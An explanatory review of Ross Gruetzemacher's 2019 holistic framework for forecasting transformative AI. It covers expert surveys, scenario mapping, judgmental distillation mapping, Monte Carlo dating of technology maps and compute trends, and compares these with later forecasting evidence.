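# Ross Gruetzemacher's Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI (2019)

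## Why Gruetzemacher wanted more than expert surveys and dates

In 2019 Ross Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral student at Auburn University, published *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* in the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. The paper is about how to forecast the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to reshape society. Most earlier forecasters had asked experts for a date. Gruetzemacher proposed that an organisation regularly, perhaps once a year, collect trend data, expert opinion and imagined scenarios, merge them into a map of future technologies with probable arrival dates, and plan from the map. Gruetzemacher devised a new technique, judgmental distillation mapping, to do the merging. The paper proposes this process but contains no forecast.

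### The target

Gruetzemacher defines transformative AI as any set of AI technologies with the potential to "dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life for social groups". Forecasters had more often tried to predict human-level AI (HLAI), which matches people across a broad range of abilities. Gruetzemacher treats forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "high-level machine intelligence" as forecasts of HLAI.

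There are two reasons for preferring the wider target. In 2019 HLAI had no agreed test, partly because nobody knew how to build it. And AI could change society severely without ever reaching human level. In the extreme case, which the researcher Eric Drexler calls "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems could together transform society. A forecaster who watched only for a single human-like machine would miss that outcome.

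The wider target is hard to define precisely. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) compared four definitions of transformative AI by other writers and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous, including Holden Karnofsky's, which requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition in the framework paper is no more precise. Nobody could name the day on which social structures had been "dramatically" reshaped, so nobody could score a forecast that gives only a date for transformative AI. The vagueness is less of a problem for a map whose entries are particular technologies.

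### Data and opinion

Statistical forecasting uses past data, and its methods range from extending a trend line to running complex models. When data are scarce, forecasters usually turn instead to judgmental forecasting, which uses people's opinions.

The most common judgmental method is the survey, in which experts answer without conferring. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously over two or more rounds. Between rounds, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers so that they can reconsider. A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as a probability, and careless traders lose money. Superforecasting uses a formula to pool estimates from people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

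Gruetzemacher found no clear winner among these methods in the literature. Prediction markets do better on short, simple questions, while Delphi suits a wider range, including very uncertain ones. Superforecasters beat markets on near-term geopolitics but, by Gruetzemacher's account, do no better than chance on events more than five years away. None of the comparisons Gruetzemacher found had tested the methods on technology forecasting, let alone AI, so any ranking had to rely on results from other subjects.

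### The case for combining methods

Transformative AI has never arrived, so forecasters have no past arrivals to extrapolate from. Gruetzemacher wants them to use data on related quantities, such as the computing power that developers use to train AI systems. But they still have to rely on opinion to decide how much computing power would be enough for transformative AI, if any amount would.

Forecasters also don't know exactly what they are looking for. HLAI might come from one algorithm or from many components working together, and the term has no settled meaning. Survey answers show how much this matters. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and, in a question meant to be logically equivalent, when AI would outperform people at all jobs. The median answers were 45 years and 120 years. The gap remained in a 2023 survey,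 where the medians for the corresponding questions were 2047 and 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). One year earlier, the median for the first question had been 2060.

A date also doesn't describe the path to advanced AI, so two experts who both answer "2045" may have quite different technologies in mind. A companion paper, *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019), describes a 2009 workshop at which 13 HLAI researchers tried to draw a roadmap. The researchers tended to favour paths that suited their own work, and the group produced a loose arrangement of milestones. The organisers later compared HLAI to a mountain peak with many ways up, where it is hard to tell which is easiest until someone reaches the top.

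Gruetzemacher and Paradice take this disagreement as a reason to chart many paths at once. It also counts slightly against their approach, because if 13 people with a shared speciality could not agree on one path, a larger and more mixed group may not agree on a map of many. The premise about surveys is also somewhat too strong, because researchers can survey experts about paths. Seth Baum and colleagues did so at a 2009 AGI conference and found that experts disagreed about the order of certain milestones.

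Planners need to know the route to transformative AI as well as the date. An agency that knows only that transformative AI is expected in 2045 cannot tell which developments should alarm it in 2030. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view from current evidence. They recommend that governments prepare for a range of AI futures and agree in advance on the observable events that should make them revise their plans. Dates still matter, and Gruetzemacher objects only to forecasts that contain nothing else. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues accept that on such a schedule events might overtake much of the preparation they recommend.

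From these premises, Gruetzemacher concludes that forecasters should combine data, opinion and scenarios. In the 2020 dissertation *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher goes further and calls the combination necessary. The premises support this, since a survey or a trend alone omits something planners want, but they do not establish that a combination would be more accurate. Gruetzemacher relies for that on the general forecasting literature, in which pooling forecasts that draw on different information can help when uncertainty is high.

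### Trend lines against experts

Gruetzemacher cites a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues that supports statistical methods for predicting technological progress. He also cites a 2012 retrospective by Mullins, for the Tauri Group in Virginia, which found that statistical technology forecasts had been more accurate than other kinds, and that forecasts about computers and autonomous systems had been the most predictable. Those fields are the closest to AI, so this finding weakens the case for his framework. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, meanwhile, reviewed past predictions of AI and found that the experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts.

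Gruetzemacher replies that statistical methods perform badly when data are scarce, uncertainty is large and the system is complex, all of which are true of AI forecasting. The paper also quotes Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell's warning that "simply extrapolating past trends will be misleading". The framework still combines extrapolation with expert judgement. Its organisers would show experts a trend line, ask whether they think it reasonable, and have them explain any correction.

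That answers someone who wants to drop judgment altogether, but it is a weaker answer to Armstrong and Sotala. If experts predict AI badly, their corrections might make a good trend line less accurate, and only a trial could show whether that happens.

Later evidence doesn't clearly favor either side. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters, according to the institute's own summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Language models did significantly better than the forecasters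 expected on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general academic knowledge.

Experts therefore expected slower progress than occurred, at least over three years. Sarma and colleagues say that trend extrapolation has a respectable record in neighbouring fields and that some AI trends have been consistent. They add that extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and that the link between benchmark scores and general intelligence is unclear. The second point is close to Gruetzemacher's own reason for keeping experts involved.

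### The 2018 survey

Gruetzemacher had already run a survey of the usual kind. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, questioned people at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were mainstream meetings in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The other was a conference in Prague devoted to HLAI. The team approached attendees at random, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 119 from the Stockholm group and 45 from Prague. (The completion rates in the paper, 37.5 percent for Stockholm and 50.6 percent for Prague, do not fit these counts, which give 41.6 and 37.5.)

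The researchers asked when AI could feasibly perform a given share of "human tasks" at least as well as a typical human, and they left the terms "transformative AI" and "AGI" out of the questions. They defined human tasks as everything that people are currently paid to do. Three scenarios allowed many narrow systems to divide the work, while two others required a single broadly capable system to do it all. For each scenario, respondents gave the number of years until its probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent.

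| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% of tasks | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years |
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years |
| Narrow systems, 99% of tasks | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |

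These are medians, counted from 2018. Respondents also gave a median estimate that AI could already handle 21.5 percent of human tasks, and expected 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. Individual answers to that question covered the whole scale, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw minimal value in them for quantitative forecasting.

To check how well respondents could forecast, the team added four calibration questions about events whose outcomes would soon be known. One was about the availability of self-driving cars by the end of 2019, and another was about whether OpenAI's software would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. Some of these questions were still open when the team wrote up the results, so they used a cruder test. They flagged anyone who had answered 0 or 100 percent to any of the four, which included 41 of the 157 respondents they counted as experts.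 They called the result inconclusive. Gruetzemacher nevertheless cites the survey in the framework paper as having shown that a substantial proportion of AI experts' forecasts are poorly calibrated, which is more than this test can establish.

The clearest result was that people at the HLAI conference gave earlier dates than the others and left a narrower gap between their 10 and 90 percent years, even after allowing for job, region and gender. In the four scenarios at 90 or 99 percent of tasks, the regression coefficients imply that their even-odds dates were roughly half as far away, if the logarithms are natural. The difference was weaker for the 50 percent scenario. But conference, job, region and gender together explained only 6 to 16 percent of the variation in the even-odds forecasts.

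This matters for the framework because a pooled median hides the split, and a questionnaire that asks only for years doesn't show what causes it. HLAI researchers may know more about HLAI, or people who think it is close may be more likely to make a career of it. Sarma and colleagues list this sort of selection among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. In Gruetzemacher's process, organisers would interview experts about their reasons, which might help distinguish the two explanations. The framework paper also allows for deliberately weighting samples towards people working on the most relevant projects, but this makes sense only if HLAI researchers do know more about HLAI.

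One survey answer bears on the dispute over trend lines. The team showed respondents an OpenAI chart in which the computing power behind major AI results doubled every 3.5 months, or grew about elevenfold a year. The respondents' pooled estimate of the chance that the trend would last another ten years was above 75 percent. Critics had already objected that nobody could afford such growth for long. Sarma and colleagues put growth for leading models since 2010 at fourfold to sixfold a year. The two growth rates cover different sets of systems, but they suggest that the experts endorsed a trend line they should have corrected.

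*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the journal version, keeps the main median forecasts of a 50 percent chance of automating 90 percent of tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50 years. It rounds 21.5 percent to 22. A larger difference is in the forecast for a 10 percent chance of automating 99 percent of tasks, which is 15 years in the journal abstract but 25 or 30 in the earlier table. The earlier table gives 15 years for one broad system doing 90 percent of tasks, so the difference could be a slip or the result of a fresh analysis. The journal version also gives the HLAI group's forecast of a 50 percent chance of automating 90 percent of tasks in 15 years.

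### Expert dates in 2026

All of these opinions date from 2018. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

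The 2018 respondents' date for one broad system doing 90 percent of tasks is also about 2050, but the two forecasts are not closely comparable. The institute's question leaves out physical work, which the 2018 survey included. It also sets a higher standard, requiring the system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and caps the running cost at five times that of human labour. The institute's 2050 date is also conditional, and combined with the 80 percent it implies only about a 40 percent chance by that year.

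The panel's short-range forecasts also call for some caution. The median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability would be one that takes a human 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

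## How a map of future technologies is built and dated

Gruetzemacher wants forecasters to draw the possible paths to transformative AI as a diagram, with arrows running from each technology to the ones it helps make possible. Experts date the nearest technologies directly, and a computer simulation calculates dates for the rest. He took the diagram from existing planning techniques. The dating method is newer, and he explains it in much less detail.

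### From separate stories to a network

Scenario planners usually write a few contrasting stories about the future and check an organisation's plans against each. In *From scenario planning to scenario network mapping* (2007), Dennis List, then a researcher at the University of Adelaide, says there are typically three or four stories of five to ten pages each. He objects that the stories are not connected to one another, and that they take so long to write (more than a year at Shell) that they are hard to revise when something unexpected happens.

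List's example is a 1997 study by Doug Randall of what information technology would look like in 2000. Randall asked whether computing would be interactive or passive, and whether it would serve the masses or minorities. Combining the possible answers gave four alternative futures, which all came true at the same time.

Gruetzemacher calls the alternatives to this approach scenario mapping. A technique counts as scenario mapping if it sets no strict limit on the number of scenarios and arranges them as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). An arrow means that one development helps to cause another. A "scenario" here is often just a single event or technology, so a map can hold many of them.

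He found three existing techniques of this kind and added judgmental distillation mapping (JDM). *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* compares the four:

| Technique | Typical number of scenarios | Gives numbers? | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario network mapping | 30 to 50 | No | Handles complex cases with many scenarios | Slow; needs 15 to 20 experts |
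| Cognitive maps | 8 to 24 | No | Quick workshops; useful across several organisations | Weak scenarios; little rigour |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps | 8 to 18 | Yes | Flexible; can merge several cognitive maps | Limited value for numbers and for judgement |
| JDM | 6 to 30 | Yes | Handles complex cases that need probabilities | Expensive; needs a diversity of experts |

The largest maps don't include probabilities. Gruetzemacher hoped that JDM, the technique in the last row, would supply them for fairly large maps, but the paper only proposes the technique.

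### Cognitive maps and their arithmetic

The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced cognitive maps to social science in the 1970s to diagram people's beliefs about causes. Such a map might show that someone thinks cheaper chips speed up AI research, but not by how much. In the 1980s Bart Kosko made the maps computable. In his fuzzy cognitive maps, each node has a value between 0 and 1 for the degree to which the thing it represents is present, and each arrow has a weight, usually between −1 and 1. A negative weight means the cause reduces the effect.

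*The Agentic Leash* (2026), a paper on extracting such maps with language models, gives the standard rule for updating a node:

$$x_j(t+1) = f\big(w_{1j}\,x_1(t) + w_{2j}\,x_2(t) + \dots + w_{nj}\,x_n(t)\big)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the value of node $i$ at step $t$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from node $i$ to node $j$, $n$ is the number of nodes, and $f$ is a function that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose household robots have two causes on the map, cheap sensors (value 1, weight 0.8) and strict safety rules (value 0.5, weight −0.4). The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the logistic function, a common choice for $f$, turns 0.6 into about 0.65. The user updates every node this way and repeats the calculation, so effects can travel around loops.

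Some versions also add the node's own previous value inside the brackets (*Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods*, 2026). If the robots had started at 0.3, those versions would give 0.71.

Neither version produces a date. The steps are rounds of calculation that need not correspond to years, and 0.65 is a degree of presence, not a probability of arrival. Gruetzemacher describes the JDM map as equivalent in its characteristics to a fuzzy cognitive map, but a forecaster needs some other rule to get arrival dates from it.

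### Event trees and nodes within nodes

List's own technique, scenario network mapping, is a workshop method that uses no arithmetic. About 20 people from as many interested groups as possible meet for four half-days and build event trees. Each tree has an event as its trunk, the event's causes as its roots and its outcomes as its branches. Participants then link the trees, so that an outcome of one event becomes a cause of another. List adapted the trees from a German aid agency, which used similar ones to analyse social problems.

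Participants work forward from the present, then backward from several imagined end points, and finally add other events that seem relevant or likely to cause trouble. An exercise typically collects about 200 events, too many for anyone to take in, so the group merges them into 40 or 50 larger scenarios. For each arrow linking two events, the group then asks who could make the first lead to the second, and why they would want to. The answers form a layer of motives beneath the events, with a layer of values and worldviews beneath that. In the Journal of Futures Studies, List demonstrated the technique on the Iraq War while it was still going on.

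Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought this technique the most promising for HLAI, largely because of what List calls the holonic principle. Each node is a whole made of smaller parts, and is itself part of something larger. A group with nothing useful to say about "language understanding" can therefore discuss its components instead. Gruetzemacher suggests that JDM could apply the same principle, moving from a class of jobs to one job and then to its tasks. But each further level of detail costs more, and he doubts that most organisations could afford to forecast single tasks.

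### A second attempt at the 2009 roadmap

The 13 participants in the 2009 workshop could not agree on a road to HLAI, but they produced a diagram that placed seven tests on a grid. One axis represented individual ability, based on Jean Piaget's theory of child development, and the other represented social and cultural engagement, based on Lev Vygotsky's. The test of learning to play video games in general spanned every level. The Wozniak test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, was at the difficult end, along with Nils Nilsson's test of whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do.

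Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that by 2019 advances in video games had called 43.75 percent of this diagram into question, and that language models had arguably brought the total above half. They warned against treating these figures as realistic measures of progress towards HLAI. The diagram was not a directed graph. It gave a rough order of difficulty but did not show which achievements depended on others, so a reader could not tell how much work the remaining half involved.

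They put much of the blame on technology roadmapping, which they considered not rigorous enough and too reliant on visual aids. The technique had worked for the Semiconductor Industry Association and Philips Medical Systems, but not for a group of researchers with rival designs.

In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, a 2019 conference paper, Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted List's workshop to accommodate such differences. They kept the four half-day sessions but arranged them so they could fit into two days, whereas List had allowed up to four weeks. They wanted 15 to 20 experts, because fewer than ten would give too little diversity and larger groups are slower and more chaotic.

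In the first session, which takes about three hours, participants list the core technologies behind current AI and their recent milestones. They vote with stickers on which milestones matter most, build event trees around those with the most votes, and connect the trees on a wall with ribbon. The second session takes about five hours and begins with the participants' different visions of how AGI might arrive. One group then works forward from today's technologies while another works backward from the visions, and both groups build event trees for the technologies they identify.

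In the third session, also about five hours long, participants join the two halves and vote again. They merge or remove items and look for gaps and for nodes that need breaking down, which small groups then work on. In the last session, which takes about three hours, they settle the map of technologies, which shows the components that AGI might need. They also add a second layer of milestones, which are achievements that would show progress along a path. The map leaves out List's layers of motives and worldviews.

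The new design removes one cause of the trouble in 2009, since participants don't have to agree on the best path. However, they vote in three of the four sessions, and the facilitator leads them in removing unpopular or unnecessary items. If most of them favour one approach, a minority's route to AGI could disappear from a map that is supposed to show many.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice had held only one development workshop, with early-career AGI researchers, which they used to shape the procedure. They recommended more workshops and said that a complete manual would need further research. One session with junior researchers could show whether the timetable is practical. It is much weaker evidence of how the procedure would work with senior researchers who have spent years on competing designs, the group that failed to agree in 2009.

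### Distilling the inputs into one map

The workshop's map has no dates, but it can be used as an input to JDM, which is meant to produce a smaller, dated map. The organisers of a JDM exercise start by collecting three kinds of input. The first is historical data and statistical forecasts, including the results of tech mining, which extracts signs of progress from publications and patents. The others are expert judgements, such as survey answers, and scenarios, which may come from a workshop, interviews or an earlier round of JDM.

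All this would overwhelm an expert who received it at once, so the organisers divide it into questionnaires and interview questions, with different ones for each person if necessary. They ask experts to comment on the scenarios and forecasts, and on how these relate to one another.

Gruetzemacher gives the example of showing experts a chart of a social indicator (a measure of the state of society) and having them correct its trend line. After the correction, the interviewer can ask whether the economic limits on the trend might ever change, raise other experts' objections, or ask whether AI research is really comparable to nuclear physics or rocket science. Gruetzemacher expects most questions to build on qualitative material rather than charts like this.

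Over repeated rounds, the organisers reduce the answers to one graph, with technologies as nodes and the experts' beliefs about cause and effect as arrows. The paper's text gives an expected range of 6 to 20 nodes, while its comparison table gives 6 to 30. The paper does not explain the difference, and neither range is a hard limit. The organisers don't have to decide beforehand which form transformative AI will take, because one map can include several end points, such as HLAI, comprehensive AI services, or "AI-generating algorithms", Jeff Clune's term for systems that would themselves produce general AI.

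The organisers next need dates for the first-order technologies, which are at the start of the map and can be forecast with existing methods. They can use Delphi, prediction markets or superforecasting, as long as the result is a probability distribution over dates. A prediction market would need a series of contracts with different deadlines, because a single contract that pays out if a technology exists by 2030 gives the probability for only that deadline.

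Gruetzemacher thinks these methods cannot directly forecast the technologies further along the map, so he uses simulation for those. He sees a five-year limit on superforecasting, so the technologies that superforecasters date would have to be fairly close. The date of anything expected decades from now would depend largely on the arrows, which represent experts' beliefs about what leads to what.

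### Turning links into dates

In the paper's example map, several input technologies lead to next-generation adaptive learning and next-generation language understanding, and from there towards general intelligence. The map also shows a simulated spread of dates for each of these two technologies. Gruetzemacher assigned the inputs at random, using normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and states that the map is not a forecast. Real inputs would come from experts and would not be normally distributed.

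Each arrow on the example map has a weight showing the strength of the causal relationship. The published text gives no explicit formula for turning these weights into dates, though it refers readers to an online notebook for the example's calculations. A weight of 0.7 might mean there is a 70 percent chance that the later technology requires the earlier one, or it might mean that developing the earlier one would complete 70 percent of the work on the later one. These two readings would usually give different dates.

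Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future technology requires two others, and that experts' forecasts for the arrival of each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 2 years. In each trial of a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random arrival time for each of the two, perhaps 4.2 and 6.9 years. The future technology can't arrive before the later one, so the result of that trial is 6.9 years. The results of many thousands of trials form a distribution of arrival times for the future technology.

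If the two arrivals are independent, the average wait for both is about 6.1 years, longer than 5 because often at least one is late. But both technologies might depend on the same thing, such as the supply of computing power, and would then tend to arrive early or late together. With perfect correlation they always arrive at the same moment, and the average is 5 years. If the future technology needs only one of the two, and they are independent, the average wait for whichever comes first is about 3.9 years.

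| What the future technology needs | Relation between the two arrivals | Average wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Independent | 6.1 years | 25% |
| Both | Perfectly correlated | 5 years | 50% |
| Either one | Independent | 3.9 years | 75% |

The forecasts for the two inputs are the same in every row. Experts who agree on those forecasts could still differ by 2.3 years over the result, because some think both technologies are necessary and others think either one would be enough. They would have to shift both input forecasts by 2.3 years, which is more than a standard deviation, to move the average as far.

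Partial correlation falls in between. For two required technologies with the same average $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, whose dates are jointly normal, the average wait is

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

A correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ gives 5.8 years. Separate forecasts for the two technologies contain no information about $\rho$, so the organisers would have to ask experts about it or estimate it from data, and the paper does not describe how to do either.

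The same arithmetic creates a difficulty for the holonic principle. If the organisers divide a technology into five required parts, and experts expect each part to take 5 years with a standard deviation of 2, the average wait for all five is 7.3 years, assuming the parts are independent. With ten parts, the average rises to 8.1 years and the standard deviation falls to about 1.2. Dividing the technology into more parts would therefore make its arrival appear both later and more certain, even though nobody had learned anything new about it. Experts could prevent this by giving the parts earlier dates than the whole, and allowing for correlation between the parts would reduce the effect. The calculation also leaves out the time engineers would need to combine the parts, which would make the date even later.

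### The facilitator's judgement and the bill

Decisions about how finely to divide a technology fall to the facilitator. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that breaking up the inputs and combining the answers give facilitators considerable room for their own judgement. They also choose which material each expert sees, if not everyone sees all of it, and which questions to ask. When they merge the answers they have to decide whether all experts count equally. (Builders of fuzzy cognitive maps sometimes give more weight to experts in whose judgement they have more confidence.)

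Gruetzemacher advises employing a team to build the map and allowing plenty of time. A team might catch one member's eccentric choices, but its members could easily share the same assumptions about how AI will develop. A better check would be to have two teams work separately from the same inputs and then compare their maps, which would show how much the result depends on who draws it. This would also roughly double the cost of an already expensive technique.

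JDM needs many experts and people skilled in forecasting. Gruetzemacher writes that these demands "increase" the method's practical applicability, presumably a slip for "reduce". He accepts that the number of experts is a real difficulty but thinks it extreme to call the method unworkable for that reason. He writes that academics may struggle to recruit participants, but AI companies could ask their own employees, and a well-funded charity such as Open Philanthropy could pay people properly for their time. For a yearly exercise, a gift card or help with lodging at a conference might be enough.

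These are plausible ways to recruit experts, though the first introduces its own bias. Gruetzemacher warns that the method may be hard to apply when all the experts come from one organisation. He also says a revised method could rely less on experts, but he is unsure whether that would be an improvement.

To reduce the cost of forecasting staff, Gruetzemacher suggests giving most of the work to people early in their careers and keeping experienced forecasters mainly as advisers. A single forecaster could also draw a limited map, which might be enough to show that the idea is viable. This would cost far less, but one person would make every choice about the nodes, links and questions.

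## How the parts fit into one repeating process

A map made with judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) covers only technology and goes out of date. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a cycle in which organisers would gather inputs, make the map, and then plan, with each round's results feeding into the next.

### Required and optional inputs

*A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* describes tech mining, indicators, interviews and surveys as "relatively essential" inputs for a reasonable result at a reasonable cost. The Delphi technique, superforecasting, prediction markets and the workshop for mapping paths to AGI are optional.

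Every round must also include scenarios, but the workshop is optional. Organisers can instead take scenarios from interviews or from the previous round's map. The first round has no previous map, so organisers who skip the workshop must take their scenarios from interviews.

Dates are harder to get this way. The simulation needs a probability distribution for each technology at the start of the map. Gruetzemacher recommends three methods for producing one, but all are optional. Organisers who used none of them would probably have to rely on a survey, asking for the years by which a technology has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The known weaknesses of surveys would then affect every later date on the map.

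### How an indicator enters

Technology indicators measure a technology directly, while social indicators can include economic, demographic or educational data. Gruetzemacher wants a technology indicator to measure how well the technology works, apply equally to whatever that technology replaces, and have enough past data to show a trend. Few indicators meet all three conditions, so he accepts approximations. He also prefers many indicators to a few, because he doubts that a handful can represent progress towards broadly capable AI.

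Interviewers then show the extrapolated trend to experts, who can accept, dispute or adjust it. The paper has no formula for combining the corrected trends, so the organisers have to judge how much each correction should change the map.

### The trend in computing power

Gruetzemacher thought the best technology indicator available in 2019 was the computing power used to train prominent AI systems, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had charted in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). It meets the first condition only loosely, because computing power is an input to a system and does not directly measure what the system can do.

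The framework paper gives two doubling times for this trend, 3.5 months in the text and 18 months in a table of earlier studies. The text is correct. OpenAI's original article, as quoted a day later in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), gave 3.5 months for AI training and mentioned 18 months only as the doubling time of Moore's Law, the long-running trend in computer chips. The table's figure probably comes from that comparison. OpenAI later changed the two numbers to 3.4 months and two years.

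Growth has since been slower than OpenAI's trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates it at fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (the paper's table) | 1.6-fold | 10-fold |
| 5.2 months (Epoch AI, since 2020) | 5-fold | 3,100-fold |
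| 3.5 months (OpenAI, 2012 to 2018) | 11-fold | 145,000-fold |

An expert who saw the 18-month figure would therefore be correcting a completely different forecast from one who saw 3.5 months.

Even the correct figure needed adjusting. Gruetzemacher cites critics of the trend, including Carey (2018) in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, and found the economic objection the most compelling. Training costs were rising far faster than the price of computing was falling. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars. Ten more years of doubling every 3.5 months would multiply the computing power by about 21 billion. Suppose the hardware cost $5 million at the start and each dollar bought 49 percent more computing every year, the improvement Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The hardware for a single run in 2028 would then cost about $2 quadrillion,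 while OpenAI put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year.

The experts in the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless generally expected the trend to continue for at least ten years. An interviewer following the framework could have asked them who would pay for it, and some might have changed their answers.

Experts looking at today's trend would have to consider a different adjustment, for the length of training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Leading developers should reach that limit around 2027. Growth could then slow, unless they compensate by using more chips.

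### Planning with stories, networks and games

Gruetzemacher thinks the inputs and JDM are probably enough to give AI strategy researchers the map and timelines they want. He adds a planning stage because the map omits economics, politics, public reactions and resources, which decision-makers also have to consider. Planners can do this work without AI experts, who are in short supply.

Planners would write three or four broad narrative scenarios for officials and the public, using the "intuitive logics" approach that began at the RAND Corporation and that Royal Dutch Shell popularized in the 1970s. Gruetzemacher expects politicians to accept stories more easily than a technical diagram. List had complained that such stories are disconnected and slow to revise, and the slowness would be a particular problem in a process that repeats every year.

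Planners would build a detailed scenario network for their own use, using List's workshop method modified to start from the JDM map. They could keep dividing its scenarios into smaller ones as long as this seemed useful. Gruetzemacher suggests that organisations may not want to release the network because it might contain sensitive information. An official who read only the public stories would then not see the probabilities or the disputed links behind them. Organisations could reduce this problem by publishing the technology map with the stories and withholding only the network.

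Role-playing games are the last planning tool. Military planners have long used war games to train people and to explore what might happen on a battlefield, and Shahar Avin has proposed an AI version for the same purposes. Participants might play governments and companies responding to a breakthrough on the map. If the players did something plausible that nobody had anticipated, planners could revise their scenarios and run the game again. However, a few sessions would provide little evidence of how probable such an unexpected response is.

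### Keeping politics out of the map

Leaving politics and economics until the planning stage is practical because AI researchers answer questions about AI and other people deal with the rest. But investment and regulation also affect when technologies arrive.

The computing trend is a good example. Epoch AI finds that most of the growth in training computation since 2010 has come from increased spending. Suppose experts agree that some future technology needs a training run 100 times larger than today's. At fivefold growth a year, developers could run it in about 2.9 years. If their budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, by 49 percent a year, they would need 11.5 years. The experts' technical judgement is the same in both cases. (The calculation ignores better algorithms and longer training runs.)

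AI researchers also regard money as important. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but that cutting any of the five, including funding, would have had a substantial effect. Unusually many answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

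Anyone who forecasts a technology's date therefore has to assume something about budgets and laws, and experts may assume different things. This causes trouble when planners write a scenario in which investment collapses. The map's dates will probably be too early for that scenario, but planners who push them back may count the collapse twice, because some experts had already allowed for it.

Gruetzemacher does not completely separate technology from economics and politics, since social indicators can include economic data and interviewers can ask about costs. But the map has no place to record what the experts assumed. He suggests that organisers could extend the method by running a second JDM exercise for economic and political events while keeping the technology map fixed. They could then study how AI might change politics, but not how politics might affect AI's arrival dates, because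 those dates would stay fixed.

A better remedy would be to ask experts for separate dates under two or three assumptions about investment and regulation, and to calculate a map for each. This would multiply the number of questions in an already expensive process, so organisers might do it only for the technologies experts consider most sensitive to investment or regulation. The effort looks more worthwhile now than it did in 2019. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. It expects that the leading laboratories may eventually need total production of computing power to accelerate to sustain their growth, which would require dramatic economic changes.

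### Brundage's alternative

Gruetzemacher knew of only one earlier framework for forecasting AI progress, and it does include funding. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, proposed modeling progress through its causes. Like Gruetzemacher, he was dissatisfied with forecasts that give only a date for human-level AI. He thought a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate could be useful even without dates.

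Brundage's proposal includes hardware as an explicit variable. Faster hardware can improve an algorithm's results or produce the same results sooner, and lets researchers run more experiments. Better software lets developers use more chips at once. Brundage also wanted to measure research effort, perhaps by funding or by years of work adjusted for quality. He would give more credit to systems that perform well without expert tuning.

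To connect the branches of AI, Gruetzemacher suggested a hierarchy with particular tasks at the bottom, abilities such as perception and language in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. Abilities combined in a single system could improve one another, or could be hard to combine without some loss of performance. JDM could use a similar hierarchy to account for the time engineers need to combine a technology's parts.

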